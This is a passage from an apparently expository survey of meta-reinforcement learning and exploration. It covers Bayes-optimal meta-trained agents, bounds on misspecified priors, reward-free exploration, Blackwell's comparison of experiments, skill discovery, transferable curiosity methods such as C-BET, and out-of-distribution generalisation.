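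In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the argument on problems simple enough for them to compute the best possible, or Bayes-optimal, behaviour. Ten were prediction problems, such as estimating the bias of a coin from its flips, and four were two-armed bandits. Each episode lasted 20 steps. After training, the networks' predictions and rewards were almost identical to those of the Bayes-optimal agents. Separate training runs differed at first but converged on the same behaviour.

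Mikulik and colleagues also compared how the agents worked internally. To predict coin flips, a Bayes-optimal agent needs to remember only how many heads and tails it has seen. The researchers trained a small network to translate the meta-trained agent's hidden states into these counts, and the translated counts led to almost exactly the same predictions. Translation in the opposite direction was less accurate, probably because the trained networks' hidden states also contained unnecessary details, such as the order of the flips.

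One of the bandits shows how the prior affects exploration. The first arm's chance of paying out was drawn from a distribution with a mean of 2/3, and the second arm's from one with a mean of 1/3, so the best policy begins with the first arm. If someone swapped the arms, a trained agent would begin with the one that is now worse on average. It could still switch after seeing some rewards, because its prior doesn't rule out a good second arm.

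Later work supports the result for prediction. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) states that a sufficiently expressive, fully converged network is nearly indistinguishable from an explicit Bayesian predictor, and cites confirmations in recurrent networks and Transformers. Harder problems often don't meet these conditions. According to *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, RL² improved slightly early in training on simulated locomotion and the Meta-World robot tasks, then learned almost nothing more. Mikulik and colleagues tested their agents only on tasks from the training distribution, although the agents still did well when run for 30 steps after training on 20.

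The argument about proportions stops working once the agent leaves the training distribution. Boxes 1 to 4 were never all empty in training, so no reward or penalty has shaped what the network does after finding them empty. Ortega and colleagues note that a network's behaviour after unfamiliar inputs depends on how it happens to generalise. The average of 6.5 openings assumes that the agent moves on to the unopened boxes. Another agent with the same perfect training score might go back to box 1 and repeat the sequence, never finding the prize.

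### The cost of a wrong prior

In *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021) prove a limit on how much an agent using Thompson sampling, a common strategy, loses when its training prior overlaps with the real one. At every step, a Thompson sampler draws one possible task at random from its current belief and takes the action that would be best if that task were the real one.

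Consider a bandit with H pulls. P is the true prior over tasks, P′ is the prior the agent assumes, and B is the largest possible gap between the average rewards of the best and worst arms. R is the expected total reward when tasks come from P. Then

$$\big|R(P,TS(P))-R(P,TS(P'))\big|\le 2H^2\cdot TV(P,P')\cdot B$$

TV is again the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two priors' probabilities for the same event. It equals 1 if the priors have no tasks in common.

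One factor of H arises because the two samplers can choose differently at each of the H pulls. The expected distance between their beliefs is at most 2·TV at each pull, which also limits how much their choices can differ, so the probability that their histories diverge during the trial is at most 2H·TV. The other factor of H comes from the loss caused by diverging, which is at most B for each of the H pulls.

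The bound applies to the boxes if each box is treated as an arm that pays 1 every time the agent opens it while the prize is inside. With four pulls, H = 4 and B = 1. If the agent expects the prize in boxes 1 to 4, but it is in boxes 5 to 8 in 1% of tasks, the total variation distance is 0.01 and the agent loses at most 0.32 out of a possible 4. If the prize is equally likely to be in any of the eight boxes, the distance is 1/2 and the bound is 16. If it is always in boxes 5 to 8, the distance is 1 and the bound is 32.

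No agent can lose more than HB, which is 4 here, so bounds of 16 and 32 are uninformative. In general, the bound is uninformative once the total variation distance reaches 1/(2H), which is 1/8 in this example. Priors that don't overlap far exceed that distance. When the prize is always in boxes 5 to 8, a Thompson sampler with the right prior earns 2.5 on average, and one trained with the prize in boxes 1 to 4 earns nothing.

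A better proof couldn't remove the H² for Thompson sampling in general, because Simchowitz and colleagues construct priors for which the loss comes close to H²·TV/2. Their construction uses a long horizon, many more arms than pulls and a very small distance between the priors. Their theorem extends to other algorithms whose choices change only slightly when their beliefs change slightly, but not to every Bayesian algorithm. For example, an algorithm that always pulls a particular arm if there is any chance that it is the best could change its behaviour completely after a tiny change in the prior.

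A well-trained RL² agent approximates a Bayes-optimal policy rather than Thompson sampling. For Bayes-optimal policies, a simpler argument gives a smaller limit on the loss. If total reward always lies between 0 and H, switching from P′ to P changes the average reward of any fixed policy by at most H·TV. The policy that is best under P′ can therefore do up to H·TV worse under P than under P′, and the policy that is best under P can do up to H·TV better, so the loss is at most 2H·TV. With 1% of prizes in boxes 5 to 8, the limit is 0.08 instead of 0.32. This limit also guarantees nothing when TV is 1/2 or more.

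The agent may still succeed without a guarantee, because total variation doesn't measure how similar the tasks are. If training goals all lie on a circle of radius 1 and test goals on a circle of radius 1.01, the two priors have no goals in common and the total variation distance between them is 1, yet an agent would probably manage. Its behaviour on the test goals depends on how the network generalises, which these theorems don't address.

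### Would a broader prior solve the problem?

One response is to train on so many goals that the real one is bound to be among them. If the designers put the prize in all eight boxes equally often, the agent finds it within four openings half the time, wherever it is. But prizes in boxes 1 to 4 now take 4.5 openings on average instead of 2.5. Without further clues, a prior can make some positions quicker to find only by making others slower, because any order that opens each box once takes 4.5 openings when averaged over all eight positions.

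How much extra searching a broad range of goals requires depends on how many possibilities each observation rules out. An agent that searches 1,000 boxes one at a time needs 500.5 openings on average to find the prize. If the agent could instead ask whether the prize is in a given half of the remaining boxes, it would need three questions for eight boxes and ten for 1,000. Training for a broad range of goals should therefore add much less searching in environments where a single observation rules out many possible goals.

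Breadth also helps less if the new goals are rare. Suppose the prize is in boxes 1 to 4 in 90% of training tasks and in boxes 5 to 8 in the rest. The best policy is still to open boxes 1 to 4 first, so performance on the common tasks stays the same. The agent now has a reason to move on when all four are empty, and it will always find the prize if it can open enough boxes. If it can open only four, it still never finds a prize in boxes 5 to 8. Simchowitz and colleagues make a similar distinction. Over a very long horizon, the prior only needs to give the true task a tiny probability, known as a grain of truth. But the agent may run out of time to correct its expectations when the horizon is short.

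The same applies to unfamiliar kinds of reward. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) shows that information becomes more valuable, or at least no less valuable, when a further goal with its own separate decision is added to an existing one. An agent that might later have to name the colour of the wall therefore has a reason to use the lamp, but the reason may be too weak. Suppose it has four actions and learns only afterwards whether the reward was for finding the prize or for naming the colour. All eight boxes are equally likely, and the lamp uses up one action. Switching it on lowers the chance of finding the prize from 4/8 to 3/8 and raises the chance of naming the colour from 1/8 to 1. If q is the share of tasks that reward naming the colour, the lamp is worth using when

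$$\tfrac{7}{8}\,q>\tfrac{1}{8}\,(1-q)$$

which means when q is greater than 1/8. If one training task in ten rewards naming the colour, the best policy is to leave the lamp off, and the agent will do badly on those tasks even though it trained on them. If it knew the goal before exploring, it could use the lamp only when it mattered. Reward-free exploration avoids having to choose q by preparing for every possible reward.

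In practice, designers can train only on a sample of tasks from the prior they have in mind. Tamar, Soudry and Zisselman (2021) prove in *Regularization Guarantees Generalization in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning through Algorithmic Stability* that a policy that is optimal on N sampled tasks also does well on new tasks from the same prior, if a suitable penalty is added to the training objective. Simchowitz and colleagues calculate how many tasks an agent needs to estimate the prior for certain bandits. The number grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes four times as many tasks. *Prior-Aligned Meta-RL* (2025) extends this kind of guarantee to tasks with several steps, assuming that the numbers describing each task's best policy come from a single Gaussian distribution. All these results apply to new tasks from the same prior, not to reward functions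 that the prior excludes.

No finite set of training tasks can determine how an agent will behave after histories that cannot occur in those tasks. One could copy any trained agent and arbitrarily change its behavior after only those histories. The copy would have exactly the same training score, so the score gives no reason to prefer the original. Adding tasks reduces the number of histories on which such copies can differ, but some remain as long as the training tasks leave out any possible history.

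The network and the training algorithm still make some behaviours more likely than others, and this bias can help. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) trained Transformers to infer a numerical rule from examples. Networks trained on few rules behaved like Bayesian predictors that considered only those rules, and they failed on new ones. Above roughly 2,900 training rules, the networks began to solve new problems from the wider distribution by departing from the policy that was optimal for their finite training set. The theory of Bayes-optimal meta-training would therefore have underestimated their performance on new problems.

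The variety of the training tasks can matter as well as their number. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) represented linear rules as points on a sphere and trained networks on those within a certain angle of one pole. When the training region extended to about 120°, the networks also predicted well near the opposite pole, where there were no training rules. Networks trained on a smaller region learned a specialised solution that failed there. The threshold stayed about the same regardless of the number of dimensions.

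These networks were given their examples and only had to interpret them, whereas an exploring agent has to decide which examples to collect. A method for fitting linear rules also works equally well at both poles, but searching for prizes doesn't reveal the colour of a wall. Training can still teach an agent to explore more flexibly if the designers vary the right thing. Suppose the prize is always in the same half of the boxes within a room, but the half differs between rooms. The agent can then learn to find out which half holds the prize in a new room. It opens 4.5 boxes on average in its first search there and 2.5 in later ones, whichever half it is. What it learns transfers between rooms, but it still has no reason to switch on the lamp.

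## Exploring without any reward, and what it costs

An agent that might have to find the prize or name the colour of the wall can prepare for both by opening boxes and switching on the lamp. With eight boxes, this takes at most eight actions, one for the lamp and seven for the boxes, because if the first seven boxes are empty, the prize must be in the last. Larger environments are harder to explore because an agent may need a precise sequence of actions to reach some places. An agent that moves at random can take exponentially long to reach a distant corner.

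*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* proves that an agent can prepare for every possible reward function with a manageable amount of exploration if the environment has a finite number of states and actions.

### Preparing for every reward function

The agent first explores without seeing any rewards, then receives a reward function and must plan from the data it collected. Suppose the environment has S states and A actions, each episode lasts H steps, and the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. The agent succeeds if its policy earns a total reward within ε of the best possible.

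During exploration, the algorithm makes up its own rewards. For each state s and step h, it sets a reward of 1 for being in s at step h and 0 otherwise. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then learns to collect this reward by finding the most reliable way to reach s at step h. On arrival, the agent picks an action at random, so that it eventually tries them all. Once it has policies for all SH combinations of state and step, it repeatedly draws one at random, follows it and records what happens. In a kitchen, the agent would learn a route to every cupboard, then spend the remaining time walking those routes and trying things at the end of them.

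Planning is simpler. The agent counts how often each action in each state led to each next state and treats these frequencies as the transition probabilities. A standard planning method then finds a good policy for whatever reward function the agent is given.

Some states are almost impossible to reach, and no realistic amount of exploration will show what happens there. The paper gives an example with five states, one of which the agent can reach with a probability of at most one in a million. It hardly matters what reward that state offers, because no policy can collect it often. The proof therefore considers only significant states. A state s is δ-significant at step h if

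$$\max_\pi P_h^\pi(s)\ge\delta$$

where the left-hand side is the highest probability with which any policy π reaches s at that step. The proof sets δ to ε/(2SH²). At most SH combinations of state and step fall below this threshold, any policy reaches each of them with a probability below δ, and at most H of reward remains to be collected after arriving. Ignoring all of them therefore costs at most SH·δ·H, which is ε/2.

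For every action in a significant state, the algorithm guarantees that the state and action appear together in the data at least 1/(2SAH) times as often as they would under the policy that visits that pair most. If a later reward function makes a state worth visiting, the data already include a fair number of visits to it. With enough episodes, the estimated environment predicts the total reward of every policy under every reward function to within ε. The agent then loses at most 3ε compared with the best policy, because the estimate may overrate the chosen policy by ε and underrate the best policy by ε, and the planner itself may be off by ε.

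This guarantee holds for any held-out reward, however unrelated to anything the agent has met before, even if an adversary chooses it.

### What the guarantee costs

The algorithm needs on the order of H⁵S²A/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors and smaller terms. The paper also proves that any algorithm with the same guarantee needs at least about H²S²A/ε². If the agent knows the reward function in advance, about H²SA/ε² episodes are enough. Preparing for every reward function therefore takes at least S times as many episodes, up to constants, or roughly 100 times as many in an environment with 100 states.

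To see where the extra factor comes from, suppose a corridor has several buttons, each of which opens one of 100 rooms at random, with slightly different probabilities for each button. If the agent knows the reward in each room, it only has to estimate each button's average reward, which it can do by pressing the button repeatedly. Without that knowledge, it has to estimate the probability of every room for every button, because a later reward function could reward any combination of rooms. The lower bound comes from a tree with many such corridors at the ends of its branches. For each corridor, some reward function would send the agent there, so the agent has to learn about all of them.

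Later algorithms are simpler or need fewer steps. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) directly reduces the error in the estimated value of any policy under any reward, rather than using a separate policy for every state. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists several results in which the amount of exploration needed grows more slowly with episode length, though it still grows with S², as the lower bound requires. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) concludes that learning without a reward doesn't require this extra exploration in linear Markov decision processes, where the rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features.

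An agent can also save effort by preparing for fewer goals. Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020), in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that explores without rewards and then has to find good policies for N tasks. The agent never receives the reward functions, only a sampled reward for each step in its records, as when a company looks up whether users clicked on each item it showed them.

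Their algorithm, UCBZERO, keeps a table of the total bonus the agent can expect to collect after each action. The bonus for an action shrinks with the square root of the number of times the agent has tried it. The agent always chooses the action with the highest entry, which leads it to places it has seldom visited, including ones many steps away. For N tasks it needs on the order of log(N)H⁵SA/ε² episodes, so preparing for 1,000 tasks instead of 10 only triples the factor that depends on N. For one task, the bound is the same as for the algorithm UCBZERO is based on, which sees the rewards throughout. Zhang and colleagues conclude that exploitation doesn't necessarily speed up learning and is probably needed only when the reward earned while learning counts.

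| What the agent prepares for | Episodes that suffice | Episodes that any algorithm needs |
|---|---|---|
| One reward function, known from the start | H²SA/ε² | H²SA/ε² |
| N tasks, with sampled rewards | log(N)H⁵SA/ε² | log(N)H²SA/ε² |
| Every reward function, stated in full after exploring | H⁵S²A/ε² | H²S²A/ε² |
| Unlimited tasks, with sampled rewards | no finite number | no finite number |

Exploring for N fixed tasks takes less data than exploring for all possible tasks, because errors in the estimated probabilities tend to cancel out for any particular reward function. A guarantee for every reward function must cover the one that places reward exactly where the estimates are worst. With a fixed list of tasks, the chance of misjudging any one of them falls exponentially as data accumulate, so guaranteeing accuracy on all N takes only log(N) times as much data. The S² lower bound relies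 on a number of reward functions that is exponential in S.

Sampled rewards also make the problem harder when the number of tasks grows without limit. Some tasks will have misleading samples by chance, and the agent will choose badly on those no matter how much it explores. When the agent receives the reward functions in full, as in the third row, this problem doesn't arise, and one dataset can be enough for all of them.

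These theorems settle whether exploration that serves every goal is possible, but they apply to agents that learn each environment from scratch. An agent that has explored 20 kitchens this way has to explore the next one just as thoroughly. The amount of exploration needed also grows with the number of states, and for an agent with a camera, the number of possible images is enormous.

### When one search is better for every goal

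An agent without enough time to explore everything has to choose what to look at. Ideally, one way of exploring would be better than the alternatives whatever the goal turned out to be. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) worked out when that happens. In this theory, an experiment is anything that produces a signal whose probabilities depend on some unknown fact. An exploration policy is an experiment in this sense, and the agent's records are the signal.

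Let P(x|m) be the probability that the first experiment gives signal x when the fact is m, and let Q(y|m) be the same for the second. The second experiment is a garbling of the first if there is some random procedure G for which

$$Q(y\mid m)=\sum_x G(y\mid x)\,P(x\mid m)$$

so that someone who has only the first signal can produce the second by adding noise, without knowing m. Blackwell's theorem states that the first experiment is worth at least as much as the second in every decision problem if and only if the second is a garbling of the first. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed a restriction to experiments with finitely many outcomes. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) characterises all the rankings that, like this one, have an interpretation both in terms of value and in terms of information.

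One direction of the theorem is easy to prove, because an agent with the better signal can add the noise itself and then act as it would have with the worse one. The other direction is more useful here. If adding noise to the records from search A can't produce those from search B, then B is better for some goal.

If someone reverses a tip about the two boxes at random in a quarter of cases, a tip that is correct 90% of the time becomes one that is correct 70% of the time, since 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7. So nobody can do better with the 70% tip than with the 90% tip, whatever they gain or lose by choosing each box. One experiment dominates another when its data have a deficiency of 0 (as defined in the section on measurement) for producing the other's data.

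Most pairs of experiments can't be ranked, because one ranks above another only if it is at least as good for every goal. Opening a box and switching on the lamp are unranked, because adding noise to the contents of a box can't reveal the colour of a wall, or the reverse. Two observations about the same thing can also be unranked. In the room with eight boxes, learning whether the prize is in boxes 1 to 4 and learning whether the prize's box number is even both provide exactly one bit. An agent rewarded for naming the correct half needs the first observation, and one rewarded for saying "odd" or "even" needs the second.

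The difficulty remains even when there are only two possibilities. Suppose one alarm rings in every kitchen with a fire hazard but also in 30% of the safe ones, and another never rings in a safe kitchen but misses 30% of the hazards. An inspector who must catch every hazard would choose the first alarm, and one who must avoid false alarms would choose the second. *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Renyi Divergences and Back Again* (2019) states the ranking in terms of these two kinds of error. For every test based on the worse experiment, the better one must offer a test with no more errors of either kind. The paper also studies a looser ranking, which compares many repetitions of one experiment with equally many of the other. This ranks more pairs, but not the two alarms, because however many independent readings the inspector takes, the first can still raise a false alarm and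 the second can still miss a hazard.

When exploration is limited, there is usually no single best way to explore for all goals. An agent that spends its time on cupboards and one that spends it on cables collect data suited to different goals. Reward-free exploration avoids this problem only by collecting more data, enough to plan to within ε of optimal for either goal.

### Skills that no reward has shaped

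An agent can also prepare for an unknown goal by practising behaviours instead of collecting data. In unsupervised skill discovery, the agent receives a random label z and learns to visit states that identify the label. It might learn to stand by the sink for one label and by the window for another. The training objective is the mutual information I(s; z), which is high when each label leads the agent to states that the others don't.

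*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) analyzes what such skills are good for. It describes a policy by the share of time the policy spends in each state, with later steps given less weight. If there are three states, every policy is a point in a triangle, and the policies that the environment permits fill a polygon inside it. When the reward depends only on the state, a policy's total reward is the average of the states' rewards, weighted by these shares. For any such reward, at least one of the best policies is therefore at a corner of the polygon, and each corner is best for some reward.

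Maximising mutual information always puts the skills at corners, so each is the best possible behaviour for some goal. But except in special cases, the method finds at most S distinct skills, where S is the number of states, while the region can have up to A^S corners, where A is the number of actions. With 10 states and four actions, that is at most 10 skills for up to 1,048,576 corners. In one of the paper's examples, with three states, the method finds only two skills. Using a longer or continuous label doesn't help, because the additional skills duplicate existing ones. An agent that only picks its best skill will therefore do poorly under many reward functions.

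The average of the skills is more useful than the skills themselves. Eysenbach and colleagues imagine an agent that starts from some distribution over states, ρ, and then adapts to a reward function r chosen to be as awkward as possible. Its loss is the reward it misses plus the cost of moving away from ρ:

$$\min_{\rho^*}\Big[\max_{\rho^+}\mathbb{E}_{\rho^+}[r(s)]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho^*}[r(s)]+D_{KL}(\rho^*\,\|\,\rho)\Big]$$

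Here ρ⁺ is the best possible distribution for the reward, ρ* is the one the agent ends up with, and D_KL measures how far ρ* is from ρ. The average state distribution of the skills is the starting point with the smallest worst-case loss. Pushing the skills apart also places this average as close as possible to the policy farthest from it.

The formula's treatment of adaptation is its weak point for the question of transfer. It assumes that the agent can move straight from one distribution over states to another, although learning how to do so would probably require exploring the environment. Eysenbach and colleagues describe this as a somewhat unrealistic model of learning. Their result covers where to start but leaves out any exploration the new goal might require. Behaviour foundation models take unsupervised pretraining further, with a single network that produces a policy for a reward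 function it receives later.

### Carrying an exploration policy into new environments

Parisi, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *Interesting Object, Curious Agent*, let agents explore several environments without any task, then moved the resulting policy to new environments with tasks. They argue that earlier work on curiosity treated every environment as the agent's first and rewarded only what was new to the agent. They wanted their agent to learn which things are worth interacting with in any environment, much as a person who has pressed hundreds of doorbells may still want to press the next one.

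Their method is called C-BET, for Change-Based Exploration Transfer. It pays the agent an intrinsic reward of

$$r_i(s,a,s')=\frac{1}{N(s')+N(c)}$$

where N(s′) is the number of times the agent has been in the new state and N(c) is the number of times it has seen the same change, c, between one state and the next. Bumping into a wall changes nothing, and "no change" is a very common outcome, so it soon earns little. Opening a locked door requires a key and is rare, so it earns more. In a small grid, a reward based on states alone valued walking into corners above picking up a key, while the combined reward put the key first.

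As the counts grow, the reward shrinks towards zero, and eventually all behaviours are equally good. Parisi and colleagues therefore reset the counts with a probability of 0.001 at every step. Resetting them at the start of every episode instead could leave some places unvisited. If one exit leads to a loop of two rooms and the other to a dead end, an agent whose counts start afresh each episode collects more reward by going round the loop every time, so it never visits the dead end.

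Most of the experiments used MiniGrid, a set of grid worlds with rooms, keys, doors, boxes and balls. The agent saw only the seven-by-seven area in front of it. It trained for 50 million steps in three environments with no task reward, and the experimenters then tested it in ten, seven of which were new. The tasks were to unlock a door, pick up a ball, open a box or reach a green square. In some of the new environments, the keys were hidden inside boxes, which the agent had never encountered. During testing, a second network learned the task from its rewards, while the exploration policy stayed fixed and biased the choice of actions. As the agent found rewards, the second network's influence on its actions gradually outweighed that of the exploration policy.

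The comparison methods trained on other intrinsic rewards. Count gives a reward for reaching rarely visited states. Curiosity rewards errors in predicting the next state, and Random Network Distillation rewards errors in predicting the output of a fixed random network. RIDE rewards actions that change the agent's internal description of the state. Parisi and colleagues also used each method to train agents from scratch on every task.

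Before any training on the tasks, the C-BET policy interacted with more objects and reached the goal more often than the other methods' policies. Count did well mainly in environments it had trained in, and the methods based on prediction errors behaved almost at random. Because MiniGrid is simple and predictable, the prediction errors that served as their rewards vanished early in training. Once the task rewards were switched on, C-BET agents that had explored all three environments learned fastest, and only their exploration policy transferred to a chain of six large rooms. For the prediction-based methods, transfer was mostly worse than starting from scratch. No method learned the largest environment, even though the C-BET policy had sometimes reached the goal there before task training began. Parisi and colleagues attribute this to the untrained second network, which at first adds random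 preferences to the useful ones already learned.

They repeated part of the experiment in Habitat, a simulator with realistic images of rooms. After exploring one apartment, the agent moved to seven unfamiliar scenes with different layouts, lighting and furniture. There it visited more than twice as many locations in an episode as any of the comparison agents, which in many scenes covered less ground than a random policy.

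C-BET's advantage over Count is smaller when both methods randomly reset their counts. In the main experiments, Count never reset its counts. With random resets, its untrained success rate averaged 28.35% across the ten environments and three ways of pretraining, compared with 33.64% for C-BET and 18.15% for a reward based only on changes. Much of C-BET's advantage over Count therefore seems to come from preventing the reward from fading during training.

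Another experiment shows that a higher success rate does not always mean better exploration. The agents trained in a series of rooms containing a ball that changed colour at random whenever they performed the "drop" action, wherever they stood. This is a version of the "noisy TV" problem, in which meaningless novelty holds a curious agent's attention. After training with the ball, Count used "drop" for 22.2% of its actions, up from 5.6% without it. Yet its success rate on the ten test environments rose from 9.72% to 17.90%. Without the ball, it had learned to waste many of its actions opening and closing doors, and using "drop" partly replaced that habit. C-BET's use of "drop" rose from 6.0% to 12.8%, and its success rate fell from 11.37% to 9.76%.

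Parisi and colleagues warn that exploration may conflict with the task. Their method assumes that seeking rare changes helps an agent find rewards, but an environment may contain dangerous states or harmful objects that attracted the agent during pretraining. A highly exploratory policy could then make the agent take longer to find rewards. They also give the example of a self-driving car, which must not run people over out of curiosity. In such cases, they suggest gradually reducing the weight of the exploration policy.

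None of the ten tasks tests this. The intrinsic reward taught the agent to seek out keys, doors and boxes, and most of the tasks require them, so training and test share much of the same information. The rewards are new to the agent, but a reward for leaving every object where it is would be a much harder test. The design also makes this agent an artificial example of a general drive. Its exploration policy can't change during the task, so it keeps pushing the agent to interact with objects, whether or not that helps, until the task network learns to override it.

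### Searching for a curiosity program

C-BET carries a trained network from one environment to another, which works only if the actions and observations have the same form. Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms*, transferred a short program instead. The program calculates an intrinsic reward, which a new agent uses as it learns from scratch in each environment. They hypothesize that evolution produced curiosity because exploring early in life leads to higher rewards over a lifetime, and they wanted an automatic search to take the place of evolution.

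The programs combine up to seven operations, including small neural networks, memory buffers and nearest-neighbour comparisons. The networks adjust to the environment, so the same program can handle images or joint angles. After discarding duplicates and programs that could not work, Alet and colleagues had about 52,000 candidates. They ran half of them in a simple grid world, using each program's structure to predict which to try first. They scored each program they ran by the number of different cells the agent visited.

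The winning program has only five operations. It trains a network to predict from a state which action the agent took to reach it, then compares the network's predictions for the old and new states. The reward is high when the predictions differ, which is roughly when the agent moves between places where it tends to act differently. Of the 16 best programs, 13 were variants of this idea, which Alet and colleagues say nobody had proposed before.

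They next tested 2,000 of the programs on landing a simulated spacecraft and on swinging up a two-part pendulum. More than 90% of the programs with a clearly good score in the grid world also did well on each of these tasks. Finally, they tried the best 16 on two simulated robots, the four-legged ant and the one-legged hopper. The table gives the range within one standard deviation of the mean reward.

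| Intrinsic reward | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Constant or random | −95.3 to −39.9 | 318.5 to 525.0 |
| Programs found by the search | 67.5 to 80.0 | 589.2 to 650.6 |
| Published methods designed by people | 67.4 to 98.8 | 627.7 to 692.6 |

The programs clearly beat the meaningless rewards and roughly matched the published methods, although each program had only two runs. A grid world and a four-legged robot have almost nothing in common, so in one respect this is wider transfer than C-BET's. But only a rule for learning transferred. The ant agents had never explored anything else, and they practised for 500,000 steps with the program's rewards, whereas an RL² agent has to work out what to look for within a few episodes.

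### Rewarding exploration or rewarding results

C-BET and the curiosity programs explore widely under unfamiliar rewards because their designers made exploration the objective. Parisi and colleagues rewarded their agent for reaching rare states and causing rare changes, and Alet and colleagues selected programs by the number of cells visited. A network can evidently learn a way of exploring that doesn't depend on any task reward and use it in new environments. These results don't show whether an agent would learn the same thing from task rewards alone. RL², which trains only on task rewards, gives the agent no reason to look at anything that never affected those rewards.

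In *The Role of Exploration for Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Balloch, Kim and colleagues (2022) reviewed exploration methods for agents whose task may change without warning. They recommended that such agents keep exploring even after mastering the current task. This is sensible advice for a designer who expects a change, but an agent trained on one unchanging task would lose reward by following it. Balloch and colleagues found no existing method clearly suited to the purpose. Intrinsic rewards, for example, often need tuning to the size of the task reward, which may differ in the next task.

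More recent work still rewards exploration directly. The agents that Elmoznino and colleagues trained in 2026 gather information without a task reward, and autotelic agents explore by pursuing goals they generate themselves. Both approaches may produce better explorers than C-BET, but neither can show what ordinary task training would have produced.

Part of Alet and colleagues' study does bear on that. They also searched for the best way to combine the intrinsic reward i with the task reward r, and this time they selected candidates by how well agents performed the spacecraft task. The winner, out of 2,500, was

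$$\hat r_t=\frac{(1+i_t-t/T)\,i_t+(t/T)\,r_t}{1+i_t}$$

where t is the current step and T is the length of the agent's life. At the start, this equals the intrinsic reward alone. By the end, if the intrinsic reward is small, it is almost entirely the task reward. Selecting for results therefore favoured agents that explore early and then stop, which fits a skill better than a lasting drive. The evidence is thin, because the search started with a curiosity reward already in place and used a single environment. The schedule also follows the clock, so an agent that has found everything it needs halfway through its life will still be paid to explore.

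Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele (2024), in *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards*, went further and learned the intrinsic reward itself from task results. A recurrent network, much like the one in RL², takes an agent's experience as input and outputs a reward at each step. The outer loop trains this network to improve the agent's performance over its whole period of practice, using detailed rewards that measure progress on each task. In testing, the only task feedback the network receives is whether the agent has succeeded.

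In the tests, a simulated robot arm had to reach a point, close a door or press a button. For each kind of task, the network trained on 50 arrangements of the goal and the starting position and was then tested on 50 others. Each new agent had 4,000 steps of practice, or eight episodes. Agents that learned from the network's rewards succeeded more often than those that learned from detailed rewards written by hand.

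No one explicitly trained this network to encourage exploration, so any exploration it encourages must have helped in the training tasks. But it may encourage very little. A network trained on many agents learning to close doors, across 50 arrangements, could reward any movement towards the area where the door usually is, and agents would succeed sooner without searching. Pappalardo and colleagues report success rates, which would rise in either case. An experimenter could distinguish the two by putting the door somewhere it never was in training and checking whether the network's rewards lead the arm to search for it.

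## Meta-trained agents given rewards outside their training family

For several years, researchers tested meta-trained agents mainly on new goals from the same distribution as the training goals. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning of Structured Exploration Strategies* (Gupta, Mendonca et al., 2018) introduced MAESN, which makes random exploration more coherent. Ordinary random exploration adds separate noise to every action, so a four-legged robot hardly gets anywhere. MAESN draws one random vector at the start of each episode and feeds it to the policy throughout, so the robot might walk steadily north in one episode and west in the next. On a new task, gradient steps shift the distribution of this vector towards values that earned reward.

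Each agent trained on 100 tasks from one of three families: pushing the right block to a target, driving a wheeled robot to a hidden goal, or walking a four-legged robot to one. In training, the reward rose steadily as the robot or block got closer to the goal. In testing, the agent earned nothing until the robot or block was very close, so it had to search. MAESN learned faster than MAML, RL² and agents trained from scratch, and only MAESN adapted effectively with the four-legged robot. The learned exploration therefore still worked without a reward that guided the agent toward the goal. But the test goals lay in the same region as the training goals, and the paper's plots show the agent's paths spread over that region.

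Zhao, Abbeel and James (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, argued that most meta-RL studies test agents on variations of one task, such as running forward and running backward. They wanted tests on different tasks, such as pushing buttons after practising with cups. In one experiment, they trained a single policy for a simulated robot arm on ten tasks, then continued ordinary training on an eleventh. This worked as well as the meta-learning method Reptile and much better than PEARL, which, like RL², adapts without changing its weights. On unseen levels of the video game Coinrun, RL² did not improve in 2 million steps.

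Zhao and colleagues suggest that PEARL failed because its ten training tasks looked so different that the agent could recognise each one immediately, so it never had to learn to work out its task from experience. Training on varied tasks may therefore not teach an agent to discover its goal through exploration unless some of the tasks look alike at the start.

### Searching where the goals used to be

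Ajay, Gupta and colleagues wrote in *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that meta-trained agents often behave erratically on tasks outside their training distribution. In their example, a robot that has learned to find targets in one region explores badly when the targets come from a slightly larger one. To address this, they train several policies, each for the worst case within a different distance of the training distribution, and choose among them by trial at test time. A single policy trained for large changes would adapt more slowly to small ones, because it would search more possibilities than necessary.

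Earlier studies had found similar problems. Mendonca, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Robust to Distributional Shift via Model Identification and Experience Relabeling*, trained a simulated cheetah to run at up to 1.5 metres per second and tested it at 2.5 to 3. They also trained a four-legged robot to move in directions covering three quarters of a circle and tested it on the last quarter. All the methods they compared did worse as the test tasks moved further from the training tasks. Their own method did best by learning a model of the new rewards and using it to relabel old data. *Model-based Adversarial Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports smaller losses outside the training range when an adversarial procedure chose the training tasks than when the tasks came from a uniform or Gaussian distribution.

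An agent's own actions make these failures harder to correct. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* points out that the agent generates its own data, so the data depend on what it has learned. If it searches in the wrong place, it also fails to collect the evidence that would show its mistake.

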